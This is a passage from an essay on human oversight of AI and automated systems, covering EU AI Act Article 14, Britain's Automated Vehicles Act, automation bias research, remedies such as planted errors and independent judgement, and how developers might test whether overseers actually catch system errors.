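According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from security cameras, two people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

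Someone who can do everything on this list can notice a fault, understand it and change the outcome. But Article 14 does not specify how much time overseers should have or how many systems one person may oversee. It also regulates only what the design makes possible, so radiologists could have the training, the authority and a button to override an AI system and still agree with most of its mistakes.

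The requirement about over-reliance is probably the weakest. In Skitka's experiment, learning about automation errors did not reduce omissions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A supplier can warn a hospital about the bias, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour.

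### Later and narrower than planned

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone it. Article 14 will apply to uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. It will apply to AI in certain products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

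The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Their own safety laws will include matching requirements "in due course", and the 2026 amendment moved machinery, such as industrial robots, into the same group. Article 14 will therefore apply directly to AI that reads mammograms but not to software that steers a car, whose overseer has far less time to step in.

The technical standards that should explain what the requirements mean in practice are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Companies therefore have no official measure of whether oversight is effective, though there is still time to write one.

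### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has taken a different approach to self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because a self-driving feature is engaged. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence through the way the car drives. Instead, each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

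If such a car runs a red light while the user reads a newspaper, the company is responsible, whereas the driver would be responsible in a partly automated car without such authorisation. The Act also creates offences to stop companies from marketing driver assistance as self-driving, according to Maílis Carrilho (2026) of the website Net Zero Compare.

This makes whoever can fix the problem responsible for it. Someone reading a newspaper cannot be expected to notice a red light, but the company can fix software that misses it. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from a transport safety charity, explains that the Act still requires the user-in-charge to take over when the car issues a "transition demand", a request with a time limit.

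In the Department for Transport's simulator experiment, some people needed more than ten seconds to take over. If the limit is too short for them, they will again be responsible for something they cannot do. Much therefore depends on how long the limit is and what the car does if nobody responds.

The provision defining the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act passed, and the government is aiming for full implementation in 2027. The government has also drafted safety principles for automated vehicles, which ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and staying within defined limits among the principles' subjects. Drivers have traditionally done these jobs, so the principles at least start to assign them to the car.

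### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person with the final say. If that person cannot correct the algorithm's mistakes, the policy falsely reassures the public.

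Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the planned oversight.

The first problem is well documented, although overseers do catch some mistakes. The second is harder to establish because it depends on what agencies would have done without the policy. They might have fixed or abandoned the algorithm, but they might also have used it with no human check. The AI Act is less open to this criticism than a law that requires only a human check, because it also requires accuracy and robustness and aims oversight particularly at the risks that remain. But these other requirements help only if regulators enforce them.

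In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, examines why oversight fails. Organisations assume that a system will hand difficult cases to a person, although it may be unable to recognise them. They also assume that the person who makes the final decision does so independently and has the authority and tools to overrule the system, and that an explanation of the system's reasoning will expose its mistakes.

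In some of the examples, making staff more alert would have achieved little because their employers discouraged them from intervening. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much help each unemployed person would get. Advisers could overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for welfare overpayments by comparing income records, staff were responsible for checking debt notices, but their targets rewarded volume.

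The EDPS's account of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes is less convincing. It attributes them partly to overreliance on automation, but the Lion Air captain repeatedly countered the software.

### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the overseer often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish uses the crash of Air France 447 as an example of how badly people perform when they have to take over in an emergency at the last minute.

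The Tempe crash also fits the pattern. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which had disabled the car's emergency braking. The operator did neglect her job, but a person in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault and still bear much more of the blame than their share of the control justifies.

Blaming the operator is unfair and makes the next accident more likely, because a company that can blame an employee has less reason to change the design. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS would have investigators ask why the system let so many alerts build up, instead of why the controller did not stop the accident.

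Accountability can still help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Accountability probably helps people who have the time and information to do the job, but it would have done little for the refinery operators in the alarm flood at Milford Haven.

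### Watching the operator's eyes

The obvious remedy for inattention is to monitor the operator. A stricter timer would largely close the loophole in Ford's camera system, but drivers who look at a hazard and do nothing are harder to deal with.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the automation failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in the way, 21 of 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many seem to have expected the car to handle it. Gaze monitoring can catch a driver who is reading messages, but it cannot show that a driver is ready to act. It also requires filming drivers continuously, and they would learn to ignore its warnings if false ones were frequent.

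### Planted errors

Airports use a technique called threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine occasionally adds a fake weapon to the image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they spotted it. The EDPS recommends it to keep overseers engaged. It also makes targets more frequent, which helps because people miss targets partly because they are rare.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped volunteers keep finding rare ones afterwards. The volunteers had become more willing to report a target, not better at telling targets from harmless objects, so false alarms would probably increase too. Professional screeners use threat image projection every day, but its routine use alone does not show how many real weapons it helps them find.

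Planted errors suit work in which people review one item at a time and can be told immediately afterwards that an item was a test. A hospital could add an old mammogram with a known cancer to the day's work, as long as the fictional patient stays out of the real records. The method should not be used to plant a false engine fire warning on a passenger flight, where the crew's response could endanger people.

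### Manual practice

Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but Casner and colleagues suspected that practising a few familiar failures does not teach them to diagnose unfamiliar ones. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots to deal with control problems. Those who practised varied and unpredictable problems did better in a later surprise test than those who practised predictable ones. This is direct evidence, but the group was small.

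Simulator time is expensive. Flying more of each ordinary flight by hand is cheaper, but it adds to the crew's workload and gives them little practice at diagnosing faults. For doctors, the equivalent is to work without AI on some days. If the AI helps, patients on those days get worse care so that later patients will have a doctor who can manage without it.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

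Overseers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that are not urgent, and some radiology clinics encourage it. Fogliato and colleagues tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

The method seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them follow less of the good advice too. It also uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save. It makes most sense where a missed error would be very harmful and the person's own judgement is good.

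The EDPS recommends a similar arrangement for two overseers, in which neither knows the other's decision. Article 14 likewise requires two people to verify a biometric match separately. Independent judgements should catch more errors than Skitka's student pairs did, because the students in each pair shared a display, but using two overseers takes roughly twice as many staff as using one.

### Workload and displays

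Adaptive automation does more of the work when the operator is busy and returns some of it when the operator is less busy. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested returning work to the operator in a laboratory flight simulation. After people spent ten minutes doing an automated task by hand, they caught more of the automation's failures when it took over again.

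There is less evidence for adjusting automation to workload in real jobs. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles on safety-critical systems and repeats a claim that adaptive designs reduce mental load, but gives no figures from trials with professionals. Operators are often busiest when something is going wrong, so a system that takes over more of the work when they are busy may leave them knowing less about the problem.

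Clearer displays help if they show what the process is actually doing. At Three Mile Island, a light that showed the valve's true position would probably have helped more than any amount of vigilance. Explaining a machine's reasoning is less certain to help. In an experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of machine recommendations. They chose less accurately when a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation. Other studies that the EDPS cites conflict on whether explanations reduce or increase over-reliance, so a developer cannot assume that adding one improves oversight.

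### Limits per person

A regulator can also limit how much work each overseer takes on. For decades, US federal rules for cervical cancer screening have allowed a laboratory worker to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The rules also require a supervisor to have at least 10% of the slides judged normal checked again, and everyone who reads slides to pass a regular test on slides with known answers. Like people who supervise automated systems, these workers must find rare abnormalities in a long series of normal results.

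A fixed limit requires more staff, who will sometimes have little to do. It can also give false reassurance, because 40 robotaxis may be manageable on a normal afternoon but far too many during a power cut. A good limit would be based on the busiest conditions in which the company intends to keep operating. Zoox does something like this when it cuts the number of available robotaxis to suit its remote assistants.

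The evidence is even weaker for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues propose adding pauses that make users think, rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them work that preserves their skills. These ideas are sensible extensions of older research, but they still need testing with people who supervise agents for a living.

### What a developer should have to show

Given this patchy evidence, a developer should not get credit for oversight just because it has adopted one of these remedies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can observe people at work and measure whether they detect and correct the system's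 errors. The checklist is cheap, but a system can pass it even if its overseers fail to stop it in time.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three forms, from least to most demanding, in which a person takes over when the system fails, detects its individual errors, or works with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. A developer should say which form it claims to provide, because each needs a different test. For example, showing that a driver takes over promptly when the car alerts her does not show that she would notice an error the car fails to detect.

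A test can also make oversight look much better than it will be in service.

| | Convenient test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Obvious ones that come with an alarm | Mistakes the system really makes, including silent ones |
| Overseers | Engineers or volunteers | The people who will do the job |
| Workload | One system and no other tasks | The usual number of systems and the usual distractions |
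| Timing | Several failures in an hour | One failure after weeks or months without any |
| Result | Whether the person noticed | Whether they prevented the harm in time, and how often they intervened wrongly |

Even experts can miss far more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half of them showed cancer, they missed 12%.

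No AI was involved, so the figures do not directly measure oversight of a machine. But if a machine made 1,000 dangerous errors a year and its overseers showed the same difference, a developer who relied on the convenient test would expect 120 errors to get past them, but 300 would.

Developers should count wrong interventions for a similar reason. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. An overseer who corrects 12 of them but also reverses 15 correct decisions leaves 23 errors, three more than the system would have made alone.

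Agreement rates cannot replace such a test. Spanish police use software called VioGén to assess how much danger domestic violence victims face. According to an outside audit, officers accepted what it recommended 95% of the time. As with the physicians in Utah, only the cases where the advice was wrong could show whether the officers were deferring to it.

### The cost of testing

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tests are expensive and need people trained in experimental methods. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests after software updates or staff changes. Small companies would find such testing especially hard. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist results are unclear.

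That may be the wrong trigger, because a checklist can produce a clear result for a safeguard that does not work. It would be better to base the amount of testing on how much harm an error could do and how much of the safety case depends on the overseer.

Large organisations can also spread the testing across many overseers. If a company has 100 overseers and plants one error a month for each of them, it gets 1,200 results a year. If they catch 90%, the company can be 95% confident that the true detection rate for such errors is between about 88% and 92%. A clinic with five radiologists would get only 60 results, and the same score would give a range of about 80% to 95%. Small clinics would do better to pool their results, or to rely partly on tests the supplier has run in similar clinics.

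It is hard to test how well overseers catch rare failures, because planting errors makes them less rare. If each overseer encounters a real error once a year and a planted one every month, they will probably become better at finding errors. The measured detection rate then holds only while the planting continues. This is a good reason to make planting permanent, so that it improves detection as well as measuring it.

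Developers cannot plant failures in cars on public roads, and no simulator session can reproduce six months of uneventful commuting. But they can use test tracks, as Victor and colleagues did, and record how often and how quickly drivers correct the car's real mistakes. Those records would at least have to include near misses, unlike those from Ford's driver-monitoring module.

Some failures will be of a kind nobody has imagined, so no test can include them. Overseers will probably do worse on these than on the failures in the test. A good test result is therefore closer to an upper limit on what oversight will achieve, while a bad result is strong evidence that the safeguard is weak.

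Whoever runs the tests should also avoid creating another moral crumple zone. If most overseers miss the same planted error, disciplining them will not improve the display or reduce the workload that caused them to miss it, and it will give them a reason to find out which cases are planted.

A developer who finds this too expensive can instead leave the overseer out of the safety case and show that the system is safe enough without one. The trial of the retinal screening software IDx-DR did roughly that by measuring how well the software performed by itself.
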